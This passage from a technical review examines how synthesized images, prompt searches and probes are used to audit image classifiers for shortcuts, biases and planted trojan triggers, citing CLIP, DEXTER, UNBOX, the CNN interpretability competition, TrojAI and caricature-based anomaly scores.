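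CLIP may favor men unless the occupation suggests a woman, which could explain the student result without a link between men and success. Of the images for "a person with a low-paying job", 97 were men, about the same as the 96 for a high-paying job and the 96 for a criminal. Kazemi and colleagues report no result for a bare sentence such as "a person", which would have helped to test this explanation.

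The figures are also a poor measure of the size of the bias. Suppose the best picture of a male student has a similarity of 0.31 to the sentence, and the best picture of a female student has 0.30. A search for the highest similarity will nearly always produce a picture of a man, although CLIP would match a photograph of either student to the sentence almost equally well.

Another weakness is that the judge is a second CLIP model, which might label any figure in a hard hat "man". A further set of images partly addresses this concern, because the judge classified all 100 as women when the sentence specified a woman, as in "a female construction worker".

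The most surprising finding was that a safety filter flagged images made from CLIP for "a beautiful landscape" as sexually explicit, from three different random starts. None of the 20 words closest to that phrase in CLIP's embedding space was sexual, so an auditor who only checked words would have missed the problem. Images made for the names of female celebrities were often flagged too. For one actress, the filter flagged 94 of 100 images made from the original CLIP. Kazemi and colleagues then used the same procedure on models of the same design trained on two public datasets, and the filter flagged 43 and 53 images, so the difference came from the models.

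One result matched earlier tests by other researchers. The image for "a big dog chasing a small kitten" showed a big kitten chasing a small dog, and the earlier tests had found that shuffling the words of a sentence barely changes CLIP's similarity scores. Kazemi and colleagues also checked for sexual associations with a real photograph of the same actress, and several of the 200 words closest to it in the embedding space were sexual. They tested only one photograph for this, and they report no test on photographs for gender. They warn that CLIP doesn't normally generate images, and that what appears in these images may not affect its other uses.

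### Boats with water and horses with grass

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, got images of boats with water, cars with roads, and horses with grass or hay. They made these from *concept vectors* instead of class scores. For the concept "horse", they took 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without, and recorded the activations that each produced late in ResNet50. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe's weights form a direction $v$ in the space of activations, and the search looks for an image whose activations $f(x)$ point the same way:

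$$x^*=\arg\max_x \frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\|f(x)\|}$$

They checked the grass without relying on the images. For each of 148 concepts, they collected photographs that did not contain the concept but that the probe had wrongly flagged. For "horse", many of these would probably be empty fields. They then trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from other photographs without the concept, so the second "horse" probe was trained without any photographs of horses. When they tested the second probes on whether the concept was actually present, the probes were right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. Accompanying cues alone were therefore enough for about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

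The two probes' directions were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the shared part from the vector for "car", the road and vegetation largely disappeared from the synthesized image.

This is the most thoroughly confirmed of the unplanted shortcuts, but it was found in the probe, not in ResNet50's own class scores. A probe trained on 100 photographs can easily pick up grass, while ResNet50 learned from over a million and may recognize a horse on a beach. Grass in the synthesized image would give an auditor reason to distrust the concept vector, but not yet the classifier.

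### Searching over words with an image generator

Newer methods leave the drawing to a text-to-image model and search for the words to give it. *DEXTER*, published in October 2025, works as follows:

1. The program starts with a sentence that has several blanks, roughly "a picture of a ... with ... and ...".
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, chooses a word for each blank. A list of 768 adjustable numbers placed before the sentence steers its choices.
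3. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draws the completed sentence.
4. The classifier under inspection gives the image a probability $p_k$ for the chosen class, and the program computes the loss $-\log p_k$.
5. Backpropagation runs through the classifier, the image generator and the choice of words to find how the 768 numbers should change. All the models stay fixed.
6. The program updates the numbers and repeats the process, for about ten minutes per class.

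The signal in step 5 is weak after passing through many parts, so the program also pulls each blank toward the word with the best average result so far. Without this extra term, the method mostly fails.

After the search ends, a language model captions 50 images that the classifier assigned to the class. A second copy of the language model reads the captions and writes a report, which must end by stating whether the class is biased.

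The developers tested DEXTER on 30 ImageNet classes, using a version of ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They relied on Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have marked a network's five most important internal features for each class as either core or spurious. In 15 of the classes, including "ballplayer", "snorkel" and "dogsled", all five features were spurious. In the other 15, including "lion" and "cello", all five were core. For each class, they generated 100 images from the final sentence and counted how many the classifier assigned to the class. They compared this with three other ways of writing the sentence, including an earlier search method called DiffExplainer:

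| Source of the sentence | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

Compared with using the class name alone, the search raised the percentage of images that got the right label by 20 points for the classes with spurious features, but hardly at all for those with core features. This is what one would expect if the classifier responds to surroundings that the generator doesn't always draw when it gets only the name. But results varied widely between classes, and a higher percentage doesn't mean that anyone correctly identified a shortcut.

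A second test came closer to confirmation. The developers added phrases from each written report to the bare class name, and the average share of images with the right label rose from 64.7 to 81.1 percent. It rose for 20 classes, fell for three and stayed the same for seven. For "snorkel mask", adding young people and sharks raised the share from 41 to 94 percent. For "baseball player", adding female athletes and softball raised it from 98 to 100. For "rifle", adding people in dark clothing, among other details, lowered it from 85 to 68, which the developers consider the only clear failure.

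The expanded prompts still name the object, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies on the added context. None of the images for "a picture of a puck" got the right label, but 79 percent did after the developers added ice hockey and players to the prompt. Perhaps the classifier relies on the players and the ice, or perhaps Stable Diffusion doesn't draw a hockey puck unless the prompt mentions hockey. Either would produce the same numbers. Some of the added phrases also describe intended features. Adding books raised the result for "library", but a classifier that expects books in a library has not learned a shortcut.

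The developers also used the words to repair a classifier that had learned to recognize blond hair from celebrity photographs with few blond men. For the blond class, the search returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". The developers sorted the training photographs into groups using these words, then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on the group with the worst results. Accuracy on that group was 91.3 percent, compared with 47.7 percent after ordinary training and 90.0 percent when the same method used the true group labels. This is good evidence that the words identified a cue the classifier relied on. However, the repair required the training photographs, and researchers already knew about the shortage of blond men, which is why they use this dataset as a benchmark.

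### Searching without access to the model's internals

An outside auditor often can't run backpropagation, because many companies offer their classifiers only through an interface that returns probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, replaced the gradient with written advice. An image generator called FLUX begins by drawing "a picture of a random object", and the classifier returns a probability $s_t$ for the class under inspection. The program then computes two numbers:

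$$T_t=s_t-\bar s_{t-1},\qquad I_t=\max(0,\;\tau-s_t)$$

The first compares the new probability with a running average of earlier ones, and the second measures how far the new probability falls below a threshold $\tau$. The program turns these into a short remark, for instance that confidence has improved but is still very low. One language model uses the remark to generate a suggested change to the prompt, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. Neither model needs the class name.

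The program also stores the prompts that did well, splits them into words, uses FLUX to draw each word by itself, and keeps the five words whose images get the highest probabilities. It stops when the classifier has given the right label ten times in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes 15 seconds on two high-end graphics cards, so a class that uses all 1,000 steps takes more than four hours.

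In one finding, close to the baseball field example, ResNet50's "baseball player" class depended more on scenery typical of outdoor sports than on anything specific to baseball, and it overlapped with soccer. "Snorkel" responded to water, waves and sea animals, and "daisy" to the greenery around the flower. In a vision transformer, scenes of typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, classrooms and notice boards activated "library", and straight edges activated "horizontal bar".

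Carnemolla and colleagues support these findings with example images, lists of words, and heat maps of the regions that influenced the label, but they did not test them on altered photographs. They used the same 30 classes as DEXTER, so their findings can be roughly compared with the human annotations. "Baseball player", "snorkel", "space bar" and "horizontal bar" are in the half with spurious features, but "daisy" and "library" are in the half with only core features. The annotations describe a different network, so UNBOX may still be right about those two. The two methods also suggested different cues for "baseball player", scenery in one case and women and softball in the other. The networks differed here too, and neither paper includes a test that would show which cue mattered more.

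The measured results concern how well the five words describe each class. Carnemolla and colleagues used a language model to rate how close the words were in meaning to the class name. They also compared them with common keywords from captions of 100 training images per class. CLIPDissect, which needs both the model's weights and a set of images, served as one of the baselines:

| Method | ResNet50, class name | ResNet50, captions | Transformer, class name | Transformer, captions |
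|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These are good results for a method that uses only probabilities, but they don't measure how well it finds shortcuts. If a classifier recognizes snorkels by waves and fish, a method that correctly returned "waves" and "fish" would score lower on the class-name comparison than one that returned "snorkel", as Carnemolla and colleagues point out. A failed search would also score low, so a low score could mean either a shortcut or a failed search. The comparison with captions has a different problem, since a method can score well by naming things in the training images that the classifier ignores.

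In the blond-hair test, retraining based on the method's words gave 90.0 percent accuracy on the worst group, close to DEXTER's 91.3 percent. For this task, the search started from "a picture of a celebrity", a small hint that a real auditor would usually have.

### Did the generator add the grass?

As with the lawn mower, the generator may have added grass to the horse image because grass appeared in its own training pictures. This objection doesn't apply to the dumbbells, the gowns, the CLIP images or the concept vectors, because none of those used a learned generator.

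*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct what people imagine from their brain activity, which have run into a similar problem. A strong image generator can produce a convincing photograph from a signal that contains little more than the category. As the signal weakens, the result approaches the generator's typical picture of that category. A classifier audit could go wrong in the same way if the classifier contributed only "horse" and the generator supplied everything else.

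A formula that Zhou, Luo and colleagues use suggests what to compare. In an ideal guided search, the images come from the distribution

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the generator's own distribution of images, $s$ is the score, $\beta$ sets how strongly the score guides the result, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Among images of horses, it follows that

$$\frac{q(\text{grass}\mid\text{horse})}{p(\text{grass}\mid\text{horse})}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta s}\mid\text{horse, grass}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta s}\mid\text{horse}\big]}$$

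The left side compares how often grass appears in guided and unguided images of horses. Suppose the generator puts grass in 70 percent of its horse images without a classifier. If 70 percent of the guided images also have grass, the classifier has not contributed to it. If 95 percent do, images with grass must tend to score higher. DEXTER and UNBOX search for the best prompt instead of sampling from $q$, so the ratio is only a rough guide for them. The ratio is also useless if the generator puts grass under every horse, because both shares are then 100 percent regardless of the classifier.

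DEXTER had the images for such a comparison, 100 per class generated from the class name alone. It compared how often these images got the right label, but not what else appeared in them.

In one of the other controls, the search started from a misleading first word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final images got the right label 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for ordinary starts. The search evidently recovers from a bad start, but this doesn't address the objection, because a generator that associates horses with grass will do so wherever the search begins.

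Keeping the generator and changing the classifier is a better control, because any bias from the generator should then affect both results equally. The developers trained one classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties using balanced data, and another using data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The reports on the second classifier included this gender imbalance, while those on the first included no significant gender bias. The comparison of CLIP models trained on different data uses the same kind of control. However, the reports on the biased classifier also listed skin tone and idealized facial features as biases, which nobody had deliberately introduced. The developers did not check whether these biases were real. A single pair of classifiers also can't show how often such reports are right.

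The most direct test is to generate images that show the cue without the object. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, did this for six ImageNet classes. For each class, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on six photographs from Spurious ImageNet, a collection of images that show a cue without the object. They then generated 75 new images per class and ran four classifiers on them. For "hummingbird", the cue was red flowers, and the classifiers labeled between 60 and 100 percent of the generated images "hummingbird". For "koala", the range was 52 to 79 percent. Regardless of the generator's biases, a classifier that labels a picture of flowers "hummingbird" is relying on something other than the bird.

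MaungMaung and colleagues chose starting photographs that had already fooled all four classifiers, so these percentages don't estimate how often the classifiers make such mistakes on ordinary photographs. The label also changed when the color of the flower was changed, and the classifiers often stopped predicting "hummingbird" when the generated image clearly showed a new background, such as a market.

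UNBOX includes something close to this test when it draws each word separately. If FLUX draws "wave" and the classifier labels the image "snorkel", the wave was enough to produce the label, provided that FLUX didn't add a swimmer with a snorkel. But in the class experiments, the program took words from any prompt that reached a probability of 1 percent. That is ten times the average for each of 1,000 classes, but far too low to decide the label. The list can therefore include words that can't produce the label by themselves.

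An auditor should also check that the generator can draw the class without the suspected shortcut. *Seeing Without Seeing* describes a "recovery check", in which researchers give the generator the true features of a known image and see whether it reproduces that image. Systems that work through text tend to return an image with similar content but a different appearance. For a classifier, the auditor could run a similar check by requesting a horse in a concrete yard or a baseball player in a living room. If the grass keeps appearing, this generator can't help the auditor decide whether the classifier relies on it.

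Searching through text also limits an audit to cues that can be described in words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues call this an information bottleneck. Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's howler monkey photographs, which often show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes that are hard to describe. In their tests, changes to the prompt barely affected the probability, and the search kept changing direction without settling on a description.

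### Successes are easier to publish than misses

The howler monkey case is unusual because researchers rarely describe a shortcut that their method missed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report another. Their probes for "building" and some other concepts often responded to an upper corner of the photograph, perhaps because sky in that position suggests an outdoor scene. Heat maps revealed this, but the synthesized images did not easily show it. This may be partly because synthesis used random rotations and crops, which tend to average out any cue that depends on position.

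Most of the other finds were reported without a count of failures. Mordvintsev and colleagues don't report how many classes they examined before choosing the dumbbell. Tagade and Rumbelow tested predictions for two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and don't explain how they picked them. Even if prototypes had a suspicious-looking background by accident in only 2 percent of classes, 1,000 classes would yield 20 striking examples. Both of Tagade and Rumbelow's predictions came true, at least in direction, but a method that is often wrong could also get two predictions right.

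The 30 classes used for DEXTER could have provided a better estimate. Annotators had divided them into 15 with spurious features and 15 without, and every DEXTER report ends with a verdict on bias. Comparing the verdicts with the annotations would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, although both would depend on how complete the annotations are. The DEXTER paper gives example verdicts for several classifiers, including "biased" for baseball players in all four networks compared, but no overall tally.

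## How often do people identify a planted cue from synthesized images?

Researchers who plant a cue in a network know the right answer, so they can show people the synthesized images and measure what share identify the cue. They can't measure this for finds like the dumbbell's arms. Security researchers call a network with a planted cue a trojaned network and the cue its trigger.

### Twelve triggers in one network

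In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 triggers into one ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They randomly picked the wrong label that each trigger was meant to produce, so a trigger is normally unrelated to its label. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 points.

Four of the triggers are patches, small pictures pasted onto a photograph. The network labels almost any photograph with a smiley face pasted on it "bullfrog". Another four are styles, which give the whole photograph the look of another image, such as elephant skin or wood grain. The last four are natural objects in the scene. For example, the network tends to label a photograph containing a fork "cicada". The object triggers are the most like a baseball field, because nobody has to alter the photograph.

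Half of the patches and styles work on any photograph, and the other half only on photographs of one class. A green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but isn't meant to affect photographs of anything else. Casper and colleagues included the class-specific ones because some real failures come from an unusual combination of features.

### Nine methods and ten surveys

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods, two of which make class prototypes by maximizing the score of the wrong label. One is the Fourier method, and the other uses a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. Two more methods apply the same techniques to units inside the network. To choose these units, they doubled the activation of each unit in the last layer before the class scores and kept the ten whose doubling raised the affected class's score most.

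The other five methods look for something that changes the label when it is added to a photograph:

- TABOR adjusts the pixels of a region and penalizes the region's size.
- The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a patch while varying the photograph and the patch's position.
- Two methods, called robust feature-level adversaries, use an image generator. One adjusts the generator's internal activations to make a single patch, and the other retrains the generator to make many.
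- SNAFUE starts from patches made with a generator, then searches about 265,000 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations in the network.

Each method made 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They then surveyed 1,000 people. For each of the nine methods, 100 people saw only that method's images, and another 100 people saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants looked at the images and chose from eight options, shown as pictures for patches and styles or as words for objects. The wrong options were similar to the correct one in color or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time.

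### The best score was 49 percent

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the call for entries to a later contest, reports that the combined images did best, with a score of 49 percent. Their lead over the best single methods was not statistically significant.

Some of those right answers were lucky guesses. If a share $r$ of the answers came from recognizing the trigger and the rest were random choices among eight options, then

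$$0.49=r+\frac{1-r}{8},\qquad r=\frac{0.49-0.125}{0.875}\approx 0.42$$

People recognized the trigger about 42 percent of the time. Even that figure may overstate how well they recognized it, because an image that only vaguely resembles a fork may be enough to rule out the other seven options. Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's images, which were essentially noise, happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones.

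The CPPN method was among the best, along with SNAFUE and the two methods that used a generator. The Fourier method was among the worst, although it maximizes the same class score as the CPPN method. An auditor who had tried only the Fourier method would have concluded that prototypes don't reveal triggers.

Images of the class output also helped people more than images of the network's internal units. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, and each unit also responds to features unrelated to the trigger. Some of the gap may be due to the software, which failed on some internal units and returned plain gray images.

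No method worked for the four style triggers. If people did no better than chance on those, they must have been right about 67 percent of the time on the other eight when shown the combined images. The failure on style triggers matters for scene bias because a model could respond to a lawn's overall color and texture, which are closer to a style than to an object.

Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the survey questions, and it did worse than people. They tested 16 kinds of heat map on photographs containing a patch trigger, and most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the patch. Synthesis was useful by comparison because it didn't require a photograph containing the trigger.

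### A new record in 2024

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which used the same network and the same kind of survey. Entrants had to beat an identification rate of 49 percent. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists Yun's team first, with a new record. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third, and Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation fourth.

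Yun's team retrained an image generator to make patches that produce the wrong label, and also used differences between the trojaned network's predictions and an ordinary network's. FEUD first synthesizes a patch, then has one model describe it and another redraw it using the description.

Scores for each of FEUD's triggers appear in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program. The third column below gives the share of held-out images on which the trigger works, and the last gives the share of people who identified it:

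| Trigger | Wrong label | Trigger works | People identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face (patch) | bullfrog | 95.8% | 82% |
| Clownfish (patch) | albatross | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star (patch, wallets only) | orangutan | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry (patch, red wolves only) | goose | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar (style) | vizsla | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin (style) | ice cream | 100% | 5% |
| Jelly beans (style, piggy banks only) | ruler | 96.0% | 27% |
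| Wood grain (style, ladles only) | capuchin | 82.0% | 5% |
| Fork (object) | cicada | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple (object) | bucket | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich (object) | cellphone | 37.2% | 88% |
| Donut (object) | spoonbill | 42.8% | 76% |

The last column averages 45 percent, so FEUD fell short of the earlier 49 percent, and the two entries ranked below it must have too. By type of cue, the averages are 59 percent for patches, 63 percent for objects, and exactly chance, 12.5 percent, for styles.

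The table also shows that a trigger's strength poorly predicts whether people will recognize it. Only 5 percent of people identified elephant skin, which changes the label every time, while 85 percent identified the fork, which works on fewer than a third of images. Recognition seems to depend more on whether the cue is a compact object that a patch can depict.

The 3 percent for the apple is nearly three standard errors below chance. FEUD described that patch as someone holding a blue and green object, so the images probably steered people toward a wrong option. Results like this suggest that the correction for guessing is only approximate, because people who don't recognize a trigger don't choose evenly among the options.

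Across the benchmark and the contest, at least one method helped people find each patch and object trigger. But an auditor with a new model wouldn't know which method had worked. The person looking at the apple patches couldn't tell that they were worse than the fork patches.

### Four secret triggers

The same network had four more object triggers, which the organizers kept secret. Entrants knew which labels were affected and that the triggers were natural objects. They had one guess per trigger and no list of options, so a lucky guess was much less likely than in the survey. They could use any method they liked. The column headings give the affected label, with the true trigger in parentheses:

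| Entry | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

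Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, even though these triggers worked on only 18 to 40 percent of images. This is much better than the survey results. The people guessing were researchers who knew their own tools and could study the images for as long as they liked, while the survey participants saw ten images and moved on. Researchers who made no progress may also not have submitted an entry.

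TextCAVs, one of the two entries with four right answers, doesn't synthesize images. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, measure how strongly a class score responds to a word. In ResNet50, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations $a$ in the layer before it:

$$z_k=w_k\cdot a+b_k$$

A linear map $h$ converts $T(c)$, CLIP's embedding of the word $c$, into a direction in the space of activations. Nicolson and colleagues learn $h$ beforehand from a fifth of ImageNet's training images. The network's sensitivity to the word is then

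$$S_{c,k}=w_k\cdot h(T(c))$$

A high value means that moving the activations in the direction of "carrot" raises the score for "drum". A user with a hunch can test another word almost immediately. In the automated version, a language model supplies the list of words, and the program ranks them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to each one than an ordinary ImageNet network is.

Yun's method also includes a comparison with an ordinary network, which may partly explain why these two entries did best. Someone auditing the baseball model would rarely have a suitable network to compare it with. A second model trained on the same clips would probably have learned the same shortcut, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

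### Strong features can hide a planted cue

The wrong guess of boxing gloves for the "punching bag" trigger is easy to understand, because one would expect a network to associate gloves with punching bags anyway. Tagade and Rumbelow had the same problem with prototypes. They explain in the competition report by Casper and colleagues that maximizing the class score tended to bring out the strong natural features of a class and obscure subtler ones, including triggers.

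A prototype can omit the trigger even when the trigger usually decides the label. Adding a smiley face to a photograph of a street is enough to make the model label it "bullfrog", because the street provides little evidence for any other class. But a prototype search builds its image from scratch, and filling that image with frogs may produce a higher score than adding a smiley face. The search can reach a high score without including every cue that could produce the label.

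Tagade and Rumbelow therefore replaced the class score with a cosine similarity and added a diversity term. The report doesn't specify which two vectors they compared. A natural choice would be the activations and the weights of the class:

$$\cos(a,w_k)=\frac{a\cdot w_k}{\|a\|\,\|w_k\|}$$

Suppose only two features matter for "bullfrog", frog skin with a weight of 3 and a smiley face with a weight of 1, and an image has a total activation of 1 to divide between them. The class score is highest when all the activation goes to frog skin. The cosine between the activations and the weights is highest when the activations are also in a 3-to-1 ratio, so the best image by that measure includes some of the smiley. However, an image with only frog skin already has a cosine of 0.95, so adding the smiley can raise it by only about 0.05, to the maximum of 1.

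That fits what Tagade and Rumbelow saw. Natural features still tended to dominate their images after the change, although they were able to identify three of the secret triggers using the method. They expect that finding triggers reliably would take larger batches of prototypes and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make the method hard to use on many classes.

FEUD and the method from Yun's team deal with the problem more directly by penalizing patches that resemble the affected class. Even so, FEUD's description of the jaguar trigger was a dog standing in grass, and the affected class was vizsla, a breed of dog. For the elephant skin trigger, whose label was "ice cream", the description was a plate of food.

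This penalty would be a mistake in an audit for scene bias. Pushing the search away from frogs makes a smiley face easier to find because the smiley is unrelated to bullfrogs. But a baseball field is part of what the network has learned about baseball, so the same penalty would push the search away from the field.

### Are natural shortcuts easier or harder to find?

Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. The contest organizers call it only "a basic sanity check". Most people also recognize the benchmark's triggers at once, and the triggers look out of place. A fork stands out in an image for "cicada" in a way that grass would not in an image for "playing baseball". The participants also knew there was something to find, which an auditor may not know.

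Natural shortcuts could, however, be easier to spot than planted triggers because they can be much more common in training. About one training image in 1,500 had a given object trigger and the wrong label that went with it, whereas a field appears in most baseball clips. A cue that common could become one of the strong features that dominate a prototype and hide weaker ones.

But the triggers were more common within their target classes than one in 1,500 suggests. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so that rate gives roughly 850 images with a given trigger, compared with about 1,300 real photographs in a typical class. By this estimate, about 40 percent of the images labeled "cicada" contained a fork. The triggers were still rarer than a scene shortcut, but not enormously so.

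A bigger difference is that the field and the swing appear in the same clips. A prototype may well show both, and people could easily name the field, but they still wouldn't know whether the model relies on it. The fork normally appears without a cicada, so finding a fork in the "cicada" prototype is good evidence that the network has learned the wrong thing. Natural scene shortcuts may be easier to see than planted triggers but harder to confirm.

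Nicolson and colleagues tested a planted cue closer to a scene shortcut. They trained a network on chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by their influence on the score for a collapsed lung. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the ordinary data.

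So a cue that accompanies a whole class can stand out clearly, at least when the method works with words. But devices are common among these patients, and 13 of the 50 sentences for the ordinary network also mentioned devices. An auditor with only that network would have to decide whether 13 was suspicious.

SNAFUE provides some evidence from a network without planted triggers. Casper and colleagues used it on an ordinary ResNet-18 and found that pasting a cat onto a photograph of an envelope could change the label from "envelope" to "carton". Similarly, pasting a young child onto a photograph of a tandem bicycle could change the label to "tricycle". The researchers attribute both mistakes to biases in the training photographs. Pasting also tests whether a suspected cue changes the label, which a prototype can't do.

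### Reconstructing triggers in the TrojAI program

TrojAI, which began in 2019, set a different task. Teams received networks and had to identify which ones contained triggers. One of the two main approaches was trigger inversion, which uses input synthesis to reconstruct a possible trigger. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful in the program's competitions.

They report results with this approach for five rounds of image classifiers, in which the best team's area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. These are strong results, but getting them didn't require anyone to recognize the reconstructed trigger. A program can use the size of a patch and how reliably it changes the label, even if the patch means nothing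 to a person. Reese and colleagues note that reconstructed triggers are often hard to interpret, which was the reason for developing FEUD.

In a further experiment, the researchers synthesized small patches for networks that classify traffic signs. For the trojaned networks, they examined the patches that changed the label more than 80 percent of the time. When the sign had a planted trigger, 73 percent of these patches led to the same wrong label as the trigger. Most of the recovered triggers also looked similar to the originals. However, one patch reproduced the effect of a photo filter without looking like one, so an auditor who read it as a picture of the cue would have described the wrong thing.

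Synthesized patches could also fool clean networks, but usually less reliably than planted triggers, which were designed to work almost every time. This supports the suspicion that planted triggers are easier to identify than natural weaknesses.

Reese and colleagues also suspected that "natural trojans", a term that includes learned shortcuts, were causing false alarms. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean networks. Some of these alarms could be correct detections of shortcuts. But the researchers did not establish that these networks had shortcuts, and they found no sign in their patch experiment that natural weaknesses had distorted the results.

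One of the program's tools, Ex-Ray, reduces false alarms by checking whether a reconstructed trigger matches the ordinary differences between two classes. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. This made several detectors more accurate, but the tool would also dismiss a baseball field as an ordinary difference between baseball clips and violin clips, even though an audit for scene bias is supposed to find that cue.

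According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion also works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and it can fail when several triggers lead to the same label or the trigger looks like normal data. A baseball field can fill most of the frame, varies between ballparks, and is part of the normal data.

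## Can an auditor notice a shortcut without knowing what to look for?

In the surveys by Casper and colleagues, people identified planted triggers by choosing from eight options. Someone auditing the baseball model has no such list and may not know whether there is anything to find. In 2022, two research groups tested methods under conditions closer to the auditor's, though neither tested class prototypes. One tested a related kind of synthesized image, and the other tested whether people become suspicious of a faulty model without a hint.

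### Comparing faulty networks with twelve normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether faulty networks produce noticeably different pictures from normal ones. Their normal networks were 12 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They compared these with 24 altered versions. Ten of the alterations changed the whole training method and mostly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a routine test would usually reveal them. The other 14 networks had narrower faults:

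- Six had a backdoor, so that a small change to the pixels made them misclassify almost any image.
- Four had a spurious cue. In 10 to 100 percent of their training images, the number of the correct class appeared in the bottom right corner.
- Three had never seen one of the 1,000 classes, which was backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer spaniel.
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces.

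The synthesized images in this experiment were *caricatures*. A caricature starts from a real photograph $x$. The program records the activations $f_\ell(x)$ in one layer of the network, then searches for a new image whose activations have the largest dot product with them:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x'}\; f_\ell(x')\cdot f_\ell(x)$$

Feature inversion optimizes an image to reproduce the original activations. A caricature can increase the dot product further by making the activations larger, so it exaggerates whatever the layer responded to. The search for a caricature uses the same kinds of regularizers and random transformations as a search for a class prototype, but no class score.

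Denain and Steinhardt then calculated an *anomaly score*. Let $z$ be the caricature from the network under test, and let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the caricatures that the $n=12$ normal networks give for the same photograph. With $d$ as the distance between two pictures, the score is

$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

The numerator is the average distance between the tested network's picture and the normal networks' pictures, and the denominator is the average distance among the normal networks' pictures. If these are 0.45 and 0.40, the score is about 1.13. The division accounts for the differences among normal networks, since no two produce identical pictures. For $d$, Denain and Steinhardt used LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in another network and agrees well with human judgments of similarity.

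They averaged the scores over 50 photographs and seven layers. They counted a network as flagged if its average was higher than that of every normal network. They did the same for four kinds of heat map, which don't depend on a choice of layer. Caricatures flagged all ten networks with the broader alterations. The table shows how many of the other 14 each method flagged, leaving out a fourth heat map that did exactly as well as Grad-CAM:

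| Fault | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Class number in the corner | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class number is the fault most like a baseball field, because it appears with the correct label. Caricatures flagged only one of the four networks with this fault, and that may have been luck. A thirteenth normal network would score higher than the other twelve about one time in 13, so the chance of at least one such result among four independent networks is about 27 percent.

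The backdoor result is much better but has limited value for discovery. The 50 photographs didn't contain the trigger, so the caricatures showed that the networks were unusual but not what was wrong with them. Half of the backdoored networks were also trained on data in which 30 to 50 percent of the images carried the trigger, which could have changed their features broadly.

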